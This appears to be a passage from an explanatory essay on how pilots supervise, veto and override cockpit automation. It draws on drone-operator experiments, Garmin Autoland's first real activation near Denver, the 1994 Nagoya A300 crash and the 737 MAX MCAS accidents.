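Aviation already has a much shorter response limit. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off, called a resolution advisory. ICAO expects pilots to begin responding within five seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* examined 1,176 advisories from a year of recordings over core European airspace. It included only advisories lasting more than eight seconds, so that each pilot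 had a chance to respond.

The aviation safety magazine HindSight (2021) answered "not quite" to the question of whether pilots follow these advisories. About 66 percent of the recorded advisories told the pilot only to level off. HindSight also noted that a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds may still need longer to reach the required rate of climb or descent. A time budget must therefore allow for the aircraft's response as well as the pilot's.

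The TCAS limit applies to a practised drill that leaves pilots little to decide. A pilot considering a veto must first understand and judge the machine's proposal. Research systems for keeping aircraft separated, a less urgent task, generally allow several tens of seconds for a response. The later discussion of overriding covers the reaction times that regulators assume in certification.

### Tests with drone operators

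Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulator where one person supervised one, two or four drones. They also varied the quality of the machine's advice. Cummings and Mitchell, who review this work, report that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones rose. But management by consent did not always reduce operators' reported workload.

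In these experiments, "management by exception" meant that the automation acted unless the operator vetoed the action within a set time, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Ruff and another group of colleagues compared it with management by consent in two further experiments, reported in the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*.

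In the first of these, operators supervised two or four drones. On each mission they judged 16 proposed route changes and checked the machine's identification of targets in 34 images with two drones, or 66 with four. They also watched for system faults and unidentified aircraft. Consent and the veto window produced similar results, probably because the operators seldom let the window expire. They averaged 12 seconds per image in both conditions, well within the time limit.

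The researchers therefore shortened the time limits and ran another experiment. Sixteen people each worked with four drones in four 16-minute trials, two under consent and two with a veto window. They had 15 or 40 seconds to check an image and 10 or 15 seconds to judge a new route. The route task was also harder than before, because they had to apply a rule to two fuel readings and a measure of the drone's resources.

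With the shorter limit, the machine processed 12.4 percent of the images automatically, compared with 1 percent with the longer limit. The illustrative lognormal model gives similar figures, about 15 percent after 15 seconds and 0.4 percent after 40. The match is partly accidental, because the operators were checking images rather than responding to an occasional cockpit warning, and some may have let the machine act on purpose.

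Operators still completed most tasks themselves, taking an average of 7.2 seconds for a route and 11.7 seconds for an image. When the machine needed their consent, they reported similar workload under both time limits. With the veto window, which was meant to save them work, they reported more work and greater difficulty when the limit was short, and they finished the images faster. Ruff and colleagues suggest that operators hurried because the machine might otherwise carry out a mistake. The trials were short, however, and the researchers expected that people might leave more to the machine as their attention flagged during a longer watch.

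In Cummings and Mitchell's later experiment, twelve people used one of four versions of the simulator, three people to each version:

- Manual: a text table of the schedule.
- Passive: the same information on a coloured timeline.
- Active: the timeline with predictions of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them.
- Super-active: the timeline with automatic arming and firing, subject to the 30-second veto.

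Each operator completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and the other with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time. During each session, messages removed some targets from the list, and the operator had to keep the drones from attacking those targets. Operators wrongly destroyed one target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones.

People with the veto window were best at answering questions about what was currently happening, although this result was only marginally significant. They were no better at predicting what would happen next, and they destroyed more wrong targets than people with the passive or active versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias, in which people accept a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it.

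That explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. The differences in wrongly destroyed targets were not statistically significant, and each group had only three members. The manual group, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. Automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes, so some operators may have missed or forgotten the messages that removed the targets.

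The active group had the lowest scores in the busy sessions, partly because they often used a button that requested later deadlines for their targets. A button for extending a veto window could cause similar trouble. Each extension gives the pilot more time for the current decision but takes up time needed for later ones.

### Why controllers struggled to step in

Giving a supervisor more time to object does not solve the problem of deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in 1999 for a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. Controllers would manage by exception, taking over only when the aircraft could not resolve a problem safely.

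Since no such system existed, the researchers created a "future incident" and asked four active controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to resolve it. The participants studied mock rulebooks for the new system, then worked together with no time limit, marking possible aircraft movements on a static picture of a radar display.

In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it had just announced a climb. The participants disagreed about whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

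One controller proposed taking direct control of all incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and might take twice the space needed. Asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres would have flooded the controllers with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have mixed them with others still choosing their own paths. A general warning was of little use when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

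The controllers reached no consensus and eventually left the problem to the incoming aircraft. Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Early on, the controllers had too little evidence to justify restricting traffic, and they would have had to restrict many aircraft because they did not know which ones were in danger. If they waited, they would learn which aircraft to control, but they would have less time to give instructions and would have to take over in a worsening situation. In other incidents in the series, involving turbulence, storms and a loss of cabin pressure, the timing of an intervention also affected how many aircraft it had to cover and how much control the controllers had to take.

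An automatic alert does not remove this dilemma. If the threshold is low, the alert comes before anyone can tell whether the problem is serious, and if it is high, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene either. After a close call they may start to intervene earlier, but then they can't tell whether each intervention was necessary. They may gradually go back to waiting longer, until another close call occurs.

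The experiment was small and exploratory. Its participants had no working displays and little practice with the new rules, which probably made agreement harder. Dekker and Woods argue that training cannot remove the basic conflict, but the experiment could not test that claim because the participants discussed each incident only once. The result is more striking in one respect, because the group could not agree on an intervention even with no time limit.

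### From the control room to the cockpit

Early intervention is easier for a pilot than it was for the controllers. A pilot normally supervises one aircraft, so does not have to decide how many to take over. The pilot also has direct authority over that aircraft and does not need other crews to accept a restriction.

The pilot must still decide when to intervene and how much control to take. Changing the planned route may be enough, or the pilot may have to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Waiting can turn a small correction into a manual recovery close to the ground. But a pilot who intervenes early by abandoning an approach uses extra fuel, delays the passengers and never learns whether the automation would have corrected the error.

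People may wait too long to intervene when they are unsure what the automation is already doing. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steelmaking, in which supervisors often let faults grow because they did not know how their own actions would interfere with the automatic correction. A pilot watching an autopilot respond to a disturbance may have the same doubt. The right response depends on whether the autopilot is recovering the aircraft or making matters worse.

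A veto window opens at a fixed threshold, so it has the same problem as alerts. In the example of the avoiding turn, a machine that opens the window 45 seconds before the last useful moment gives the pilot 35 seconds to respond. If it waits another 15 seconds for better evidence, the pilot has 20 seconds.

Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously report how difficult it is to keep the situation under control. The supervisor could then ask about the difficulty and prepare to intervene before any threshold is reached. For example, an autopilot could show that keeping the wings level requires more and more control deflection. In the China Airlines 747 accident, such a display might have given the crew an earlier reason to act, provided they were looking at it.

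## What the aircraft does when the pilot does not respond

A pilot who does not answer a proposal before it times out may just be busy. Some systems already in service treat a lack of response as a sign that the pilot is physically unable to fly, and then descend or land without anyone's approval. The first such system to land an aircraft in a real emergency did so with two conscious pilots in the cockpit.

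### Descending after a loss of cabin pressure

Losing cabin pressure at high altitude causes hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness. Pilots may not realise they need their masks, and at 35,000 feet they have about a minute or less to put them on. In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours. The aircraft crashed in South Dakota, killing all six aboard. The aviation news service The Air Current reports that this accident directly inspired the avionics manufacturer Garmin to develop its automatic landing system.

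Experience and recent training do not always protect a pilot. In September 2014 a TBM 900, a single-engine turboprop, flew on with an unresponsive pilot and crashed into the sea off Jamaica. According to FAA's *Socata TMB 700*, the pilot had about 7,100 flight hours and had completed a course a week earlier that covered emergency descents and oxygen masks. FAA's *ERA14LA424 Accident Report* (2023) notes that the aircraft's 656-page handbook had four emergency checklists for pressurisation warnings, but only one mentioned putting on a mask, and only as a suggestion.

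The later TBM 940 can descend even if the pilot does not notice the problem. Its manufacturer, Daher, says the emergency descent mode starts when the cabin altitude exceeds 11,500 feet. Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. The aircraft pitches down and descends to 15,000 feet, while its transponder sends 7700, the emergency code. By default, Garmin's software also turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). This takes it off a route where other aircraft may be flying below. Manufacturers can set a different turn or altitude.

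Gulfstream's long-range business jets automatically turn left and descend to 15,000 feet if the autopilot is on above 40,000 feet when the cabin pressure warning appears. The Airbus A350 starts the descent only if its crew does not respond to the warning.

A measured loss of cabin pressure is better evidence of danger than a pilot's silence. Starting a descent automatically is also a much smaller intervention than landing the aircraft automatically. An alert crew would normally want to descend after losing pressure, so the automatic descent does them little harm, provided there is no high ground or other traffic in the way.

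### How Autoland takes over

Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft when the pilot does not respond. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have the system, six years after it was first certified. These are mostly small aircraft and business jets, many of which one pilot can fly alone.

Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. AOPA's *Hands off* describes how it can also start by itself after a series of milder interventions. When the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly, the software first nudges the controls. If the pilot keeps resisting, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot enters Level mode and holds the aircraft level. If nobody turns Level mode off, Autoland starts.

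| What starts Autoland | Time to prevent or cancel it |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | 0 to 10 seconds before it takes control, depending on the aircraft |
| Level mode stays on | 2 minutes on the TBM 940; 60 seconds on the Cirrus Vision Jet |
| An emergency descent reaches its target altitude | The duration of the descent |
| The pilot does not interact with the aircraft | A set period of inactivity |

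The two-minute figure comes from the TBM 940's *Pilot's Operating Handbook*, and the 60-second figure from Twin & Turbine (2019). On the TBM, the two-minute countdown also runs if the pilot turned on Level mode with its button. So a healthy pilot who uses Level mode for a moment's relief and then becomes absorbed in another problem could start an automatic landing.

Accounts of what happens at the end of an emergency descent differ slightly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers the first three aircraft certified, describes a system that checks whether the pilot is responsive and starts Autoland if there is no input. In the Civil Aviation Authority's notice, Autoland starts automatically unless someone has turned off the descent mode. The difference could matter to pilots who are awake and have deliberately left the descent mode on.

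### From activation to engine shutdown

Once active, Autoland sets the transponder to 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday on the frequency the pilot last used. It also alerts Garmin by satellite. Unless terrain or obstacles are close, it then flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.

Meanwhile, the software looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles or the aircraft's remaining endurance, whichever is shorter. It ranks them by factors such as weather, wind, runway length, distance and fuel, and prefers airports with a control tower. The runway must have a published satellite-navigation approach. The software is unlikely to choose a government airfield, a very steep approach or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If it finds nothing suitable, the aircraft may climb, normally to no more than 12,500 feet, and broadcast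 that it is searching for a destination.

After choosing a runway, the aircraft broadcasts its position, its destination, the expected time to landing and the words "pilot incapacitation". It repeats its messages every five minutes on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport and 10,000 feet of the airport's elevation, it also transmits on the tower frequency every 90 seconds.

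For the passengers, the cockpit displays replace the usual flight information with a simplified map and instructions. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* gives the examples of keeping hands and feet away from the controls and preparing for landing. A spoken announcement describes each coming manoeuvre. Passengers can press a button to talk to controllers, which stops the automatic calls until at least 30 seconds after they release it.

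If the aircraft arrives too high or too fast, it descends and slows in a holding pattern. Autoland lowers the landing gear and flaps and follows the satellite approach, using a radio altimeter to time the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown. It then brakes to a stop along the runway centreline and, on many aircraft, shuts down the engines. The aircraft stays on the runway, and a final message warns other traffic.

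Everyone else has to keep clear, because Autoland does not detect other aircraft or follow controllers' instructions. It does not respond to collision-avoidance advisories, and it may land against the flow of traffic. Autoland will not break off the landing if a vehicle is on the runway. Older versions of the software may choose a closed runway. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

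A pilot who recovers can cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. As AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* explains, the display then confirms the cancellation and shows passengers how to restart Autoland if they cancelled it by accident. A confused pilot can cancel it as easily as a fit one. Requiring an alertness test first would reduce that risk, but it would also delay a capable pilot who had noticed that the aircraft was heading for a blocked runway.

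### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland in it in February 2025. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it rapidly lost cabin pressure.

Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. According to the statement, the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and started broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated.

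Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just left that airport, heard these broadcasts on the emergency frequency. He then heard a pilot, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. On the tower frequency, the automated voice gave the King Air's position as two miles south of the airport and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. The controller described the King Air to another pilot as having no radio and later cleared it to land on any runway. Another pilot waiting to land learned that the airport had closed. The King Air flew a wide circle to the southeast, lined up, and landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

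The automated message misled people on the ground. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially reported that the pilot had become incapacitated, then added an update saying that the crew had consciously chosen to use Autoland. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

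There is good evidence that at least one pilot was conscious. It includes the operator's statement, Barstad's account, and a radio recording by Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, in which one of the King Air's pilots says the crew can communicate only on the emergency frequency. The evidence for why the pilots left Autoland on is weaker because it comes from their employer, and they had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight. The FAA opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, was still deciding whether to open one, according to a statement reposted on an Italian aviation forum in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*.

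Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the crew had been in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They decided to leave the system on, watch its performance and take over if it malfunctioned. He cited the pilot in command's emergency authority under section 91.3. He also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems, meaning the pilots could not keep some parts and turn off others.

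### Choosing not to cancel

If Townsley's account is right, the King Air's pilots approved the landing, but the system had no way to record this. If nobody cancels, the software cannot distinguish two pilots who are watching closely from two who are unconscious. The crew responded to the emergency by putting on masks and talking on the radio, but Autoland still took over because they had not pressed the one button that would have registered as a response.

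Autoland therefore kept broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated, and the crew could not change radio frequency without cancelling the automatic landing. A separate control could have let the crew confirm that a pilot was awake and wanted the landing to continue. Pressing it would have corrected the broadcasts and freed the radios, so the crew could have supervised the landing and coordinated with the tower. Controllers would also have known that somebody on board could respond if the runway became blocked.

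Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the design did not prevent a functioning crew from staying at their station. But Garmin designed the system to work with a crew "able to do nothing", and worried more about frightened passengers touching the controls. So Garmin gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want during an activation, such as choosing whom to talk to. The company says it is learning from the event.

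The aircraft's approved flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may activate it, and that pilots may use it only in an emergency. None of these statements quite fits the King Air case, because the pilots had a real emergency but did not turn Autoland on, and the question was whether they should have turned it off.

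The restriction reflects how Garmin obtained certification. Airliners that land automatically in fog have two or three independent autopilots and other duplicate equipment. Regulators required less of Autoland because its safety case assumed that the crew could no longer fly, which already made survival unlikely. If an automatic landing failed once in 100 attempts, to use a hypothetical figure, it would still greatly improve the odds for passengers with no pilot, but it would be a poor choice for a healthy crew on a clear day. The King Air's crew were somewhere between those cases, with a working aircraft, bad weather and a failure they did not understand.

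To supervise the landing, the pilots also needed information that the manual didn't give. According to The Air Current, the supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that it cannot break off a landing. The supplement also has little information about failures that might appear once the system is flying. The pilots could have disconnected Autoland at any moment, but they might have had trouble knowing when to. Keeping it on may still have been sensible, since taking over would have meant flying manually in icing conditions while dealing with an unexplained pressurisation failure.

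The Air Current compares the event with the parachute that Cirrus has fitted to its small aircraft since the late 1990s. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives. Pilots have criticised some of their peers for using it when they might have landed normally. Similar criticism could make crews cancel Autoland too early, especially if they expect blame for using a system meant for incapacitated pilots.

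### Two kinds of error

A system that acts when the pilot appears incapacitated can take over from a capable pilot or fail to take over from an incapacitated one. A longer wait makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. This may be part of the reason the Vision Jet and the TBM 940 have different waiting times for Level mode, although the sources do not give the manufacturers' reasoning.

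Prompts can improve the decision because long silences are much more common than incapacity. Suppose that in every million flights, one pilot becomes incapacitated and 100 healthy pilots go quiet long enough to trigger a check. Suppose also that healthy pilots answer 99 percent of prompts and incapacitated pilots answer none.

| Evidence | Incapacitated pilots per million flights | Healthy pilots still silent per million flights | Chance that a silent pilot is incapacitated |
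|---|---|---|---|
| Long silence | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| One missed prompt | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two missed prompts | 1 | 0.01 | About 99% |

These numbers are invented, and the last row is optimistic because it treats the two prompts as independent. A pilot who misses the first because of a failed headset will probably miss the second too. A spoken prompt followed by a flashing light would work better than two spoken ones, but each prompt still takes time. After a loss of pressure at cruising altitude, the pilot may be able to respond for only a minute or less, so it makes sense for the aircraft to descend immediately and check the pilot on the way down instead of first waiting a minute for an answer.

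Prompts also fail to detect pilots who can respond but cannot fly safely. Someone with mild hypoxia may press a familiar button out of habit, and if any touch of the controls restarts the inactivity timer, a confused pilot can keep postponing the takeover. Monitoring the pilot's eyes, heart rate or breathing could detect some of these cases, although a pilot with a normal pulse may still be confused. Monitoring would also help avoid unnecessary takeovers by showing that a pilot who missed a prompt was sitting up and looking at the instruments.

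There have been too few activations to show how often either error occurs. In October 2026, Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* counted only one recorded real-world activation, the King Air's. That crew was capable, but one event cannot establish a false-activation rate. The rate would also have to include cases where pilots cancelled during the waiting period, which a count of completed landings omits. The King Air case is also hard to classify, because the software correctly detected that the cabin had lost pressure but wrongly treated the crew as incapacitated, and the crew decided to accept its help anyway.

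### When the radio link fails

Pilots of remotely piloted aircraft send commands from the ground by radio, so a lack of response may mean only that the link has failed. The aircraft cannot treat it as evidence about the pilot's condition, because the pilot may be alert and trying to regain control.

The aircraft monitors its link to the pilot. Brief interruptions are common, as when a hill or the aircraft's own wing blocks the signal, so the software waits for a set time before declaring the link lost. It then follows a plan loaded before or during the flight. A typical plan has the aircraft continue to a chosen point, climb or circle there to try to restore the link, and fly to a landing site if that fails. Some aircraft must end the flight in a safe area if they cannot reach a landing site. In American airspace the transponder code for a lost link is 7400, and controllers who see it know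 that the aircraft is flying without its pilot's commands.

If an aircraft that loses its link waits too briefly before starting its lost-link plan, a momentary interruption can send it off its cleared route. If it waits too long, it may continue towards a storm or another aircraft while nobody can redirect it. The plan can also become unsafe as the flight goes on, so the remote pilot has to keep it up to date while the link still works, and controllers need to know what it is.

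The King Air's pilots could have cancelled Autoland with one button press. A remote pilot who wants to cancel the lost-link plan must wait until the link returns. Until then, the pilot can phone controllers, but they can only move other aircraft out of the way.

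## How a pilot overrides the machine, and how that fails

A pilot can override the machine in several ways, from rejecting its plan to cutting the power to a motor. This is usually simple, because one press of a button disconnects the autopilot. But in the 1994 Nagoya crash and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, pilots pushed or pulled on the controls while automation moved a larger control surface against them.

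### From rejecting a plan to cutting the power

The table runs from the mildest contest to the strongest.

| Form of contest | What the pilot does | What the machine can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or amend a proposal | Erases a new route, or changes an altitude in it | Fly the old plan or the amended one |
| Change mode | Gives the autopilot another task, such as holding an altitude | Fly towards the new target |
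| Disconnect | Presses a button on the control wheel | Nothing through the autopilot, although other automation stays on |
| Overpower | Pushes or pulls harder than the autopilot's motor | Depending on the design, disconnect, or stay engaged and resume when the pilot lets go |
| Cut the power | Switches off a motor or a computer | Nothing that needs that equipment |

A pilot overrides the machine by taking control away from it, which can mean disconnecting it, overpowering it or cutting its power. Rejecting a plan or changing mode is not an override, because the machine is still flying the aircraft.

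Stronger overrides also leave the pilot with less automated help. After disconnecting the autopilot, the pilot has to fly by hand. Cutting power to a system can remove useful functions along with the harmful one, as it did when the A321's crew switched off two air data units.

### The steps of a contest

To override the machine, a pilot has to notice that it is doing something unwanted, identify which system is responsible, stop that system, and confirm that it has stopped.

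Gradual changes made by the machine are hard to notice. An autopilot can change the aircraft's trim, the setting that determines which way the nose moves when nobody touches the controls, while the flight path hardly changes. Once pilots notice a problem, they must identify the right system, because a disconnect button stops only the autopilot. On the A321, it could not stop alpha protection. Pilots must also be able to reach the control that stops the system and be strong enough to use it. Without confirmation that the system has disconnected, a pilot may relax while it is still engaged or keep trying to override it after it has disconnected.

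An override succeeds only if the crew completes all four steps. If, for illustration, a crew has a 90 percent chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before, its chance of completing all four is about 66 percent. A button that worked every time would raise this only to about 73 percent.

### What the certification rule requires

The American rule for autopilots on airliners is section 25.1329 of Title 14. An earlier version, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot system* (2022) reproduces, required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" so that it would not interfere with their control. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) replaced it with a longer rule. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system*, sets these requirements for disconnecting and overriding:

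- Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel, and one for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers.
- Disconnecting in normal conditions may cause only a minor disturbance. Even in abnormal conditions, recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
- Each pilot must get a visible and audible warning after the autopilot disconnects, distinct from all other cockpit warnings.
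- The cockpit must show which mode is active. The position of a selector switch does not count.
- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the controls.
- The manufacturer must assess what would happen if the system failed to disengage on command.

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's autopilot rules, though manufacturers may propose others. A pilot should be able to find the disconnect button by touch, without changing grip. The autopilot should also disconnect when a pilot pushes or pulls the controls with significant force, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force is enough to disconnect it when the aircraft is not on approach. The FAA has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to prevent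 unwanted disconnections.

A manufacturer may still choose an autopilot that stays engaged while the pilot overpowers it. With such a design, a long push or a sudden release must not create a hazard. The guidance also covers pushes too weak to disconnect an autopilot. For example, automatic trim should not work against the pilot and leave the aircraft badly out of trim when the autopilot eventually disconnects. Some backup methods of disconnecting are acceptable under the guidance, such as moving the engagement switch to "off", but pulling a circuit breaker is not.

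### When both sides can take control back

Overriding is especially unreliable when the machine can immediately take control back. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the pilot and the machine then both have pre-emption. Suppose the pilot wants to descend while the autopilot is set to climb. The pilot takes control of the elevator and lowers the nose. This moves the aircraft further from the autopilot's target, so the autopilot takes the elevator back and raises the nose. The pilot still wants to descend, and so has reason to take control again.

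If the machine can retake control after an override, it and the pilot can keep taking control from each other, because neither takeover removes the cause of the next. This continues until one of them stops or the aircraft reaches a condition that neither can correct. Meanwhile, the aircraft follows neither the pilot's plan nor the machine's. A designer can prevent this by making the machine wait after an override until the pilot hands control back.

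A conflict over control can also narrow a person's attention. Tessier and Dehais describe "attentional tunnelling", in which people concentrate so hard on one task or display that they miss alarms elsewhere. They report two experiments on this, using a ground robot rather than an aircraft.

In the first experiment, a remote operator supervised a robot that was searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took manual control and used a camera view to identify it. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and the robot started driving back to base. The battery icon on the operator's screen turned from green to orange, the mode label blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 operators did not realise that the robot had taken back control, and they kept trying to steer it towards the target.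 Eye-tracking showed that they had not looked at any of the three signs.

Eleven people took part in the second experiment. This time the system replaced the camera view for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine operators gave up control at once. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

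Most people yielded when the explanation appeared where they were already looking. But the groups were small, and a pilot feels forces on the control column that a robot operator does not. Blanking a display for four seconds could also be dangerous close to the ground. A safer version for a cockpit might put a short message, such as "autopilot still engaged", next to the flight information the pilot is using.

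### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night with 271 people aboard. The first officer was flying the Airbus A300-600 by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, an abandoned landing in which the aircraft adds power and climbs away. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later. The times below come from the official Japanese account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

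| Seconds after the lever | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggered the lever at about 1,070 feet | Thrust increased, and the aircraft soon levelled off above its descent path |
| 13 | The crew engaged both autopilots | The autopilots entered go-around mode |
| 13 to 31 | The first officer pushed the nose down | The autopilots trimmed the nose up, almost to the limit |
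| About 43 | The crew stopped using the autopilots | The trim stayed where it was |
| 57 | The captain took over at about 510 feet and pushed almost fully forward | The nose kept rising |
| 66 | The captain decided to go around | Thrust increased again, and the aircraft climbed steeply |
| 86 | The crew could not stop the climb | The aircraft stalled and began to fall from about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | | The aircraft hit the ground beside the runway |

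All 15 crew members and 249 passengers died. Seven passengers survived.

The first officer and the autopilots were moving different parts of the tail. Pushing the control column lowers the nose with the elevator. The autopilots raised the nose with the trimmable horizontal stabiliser, the large surface in front of the elevator, whose angle sets the trim. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so at its limit the stabiliser can overcome the elevator. For a while the elevator masked the stabiliser's effect, and the aircraft returned close to its normal descent path.

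Then the airspeed fell and the angle of attack rose, which triggered an automatic increase in thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust pitches the nose up, which made the imbalance worse. When the captain decided to go around, he added still more thrust.

The crew had noticed part of the problem. The captain warned the first officer twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and early on told him to disengage that mode. But selecting landing mode could not cancel go-around mode unless the crew selected a different mode first. The first officer also tried the electric trim switch on his control wheel, but that switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

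Nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew directly to the growing imbalance. The trim wheels and indicators showed the stabiliser moving, but they were outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in the dark. The sound that normally accompanies electric trimming was off because the autopilots were engaged. The autopilots had already disconnected when the captain took over, so he was struggling against the trim they had left.

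### What a push meant on the A300

According to the A300's flight manual, reprinted in the commission's report, a pilot could overpower the autopilot, but the effect depended on the mode. While the autopilot was intercepting the radio beam that leads down to the runway, a small push adjusted the flight path until the pilot let go and the autopilot resumed. In most modes, a push of more than about 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. In landing and go-around modes, the pilot could move the elevator by pushing with about 20 kilograms, but the autopilot stayed engaged and trimmed in the opposite direction.

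Airbus had provided this last kind of override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. The manual also warned that pushing against the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim, and told pilots to disconnect it instead. Crews had to remember that a push would disconnect the autopilot earlier in the flight but not near the runway.

The commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), published online in part, lists twelve causes. They include the crew's decision to continue the approach, poor coordination and the captain's late takeover. Others concern the design of the lever, the lack of a direct warning about the trim and unclear descriptions in the manual. The FAA describes the investigation as focused mainly on crew error, but the list shows how much the design contributed.

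Similar incidents had already occurred. At Helsinki in 1989, the captain of another A300 accidentally triggered the go-around levers, then pushed against the autopilot. The aircraft eventually pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots. The captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand, which moved the stabiliser itself.

In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force while the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed it until the flight control computers needed repair. The modification would probably have helped at Nagoya, where the first officer was overpowering the autopilots well above 400 feet with more force than the new threshold.

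After the accident, French and American regulators made the modification compulsory. But the revised manual of April 1995 still made an exception for landing and go-around modes below 400 feet. The NTSB had asked for an autopilot that would disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and for a clear alert whenever the stabiliser was moving. The Japanese commission also wanted Airbus to consider a function that would prevent a long push from putting the aircraft out of trim.

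### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing everyone aboard. The stabiliser again moved against the pilots' inputs, this time because of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that worked only when the autopilot was off.

According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and made the nose tend to rise slightly at high angles of attack. By trimming the nose down, MCAS was meant to make the controls feel as they had on older models. A faulty sensor could turn this into a repeated contest:

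1. One angle-of-attack sensor gives a reading that is too high. MCAS uses only that sensor, so it trims the nose down.
2. The pilot pulls back on the control column. On earlier Boeing airliners, this would stop the stabiliser from running away, but MCAS overrides that cutout.
3. The pilot uses the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which stops the movement and can reverse it.
4. After the pilot releases the switch, MCAS waits a few seconds. If the reading is still too high, it trims the nose down again.
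5. To stop the cycle, the crew must switch off power to the trim motor with two cutout switches and then turn the trim wheel by hand.

The pilot and MCAS could each take control of the stabiliser from the other. The pilot's trim switch worked while the pilot was using it, but the false reading remained and could trigger another nose-down command after the pilot released the switch. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. Several commands could therefore move it further than the pilots could counter with the elevator.

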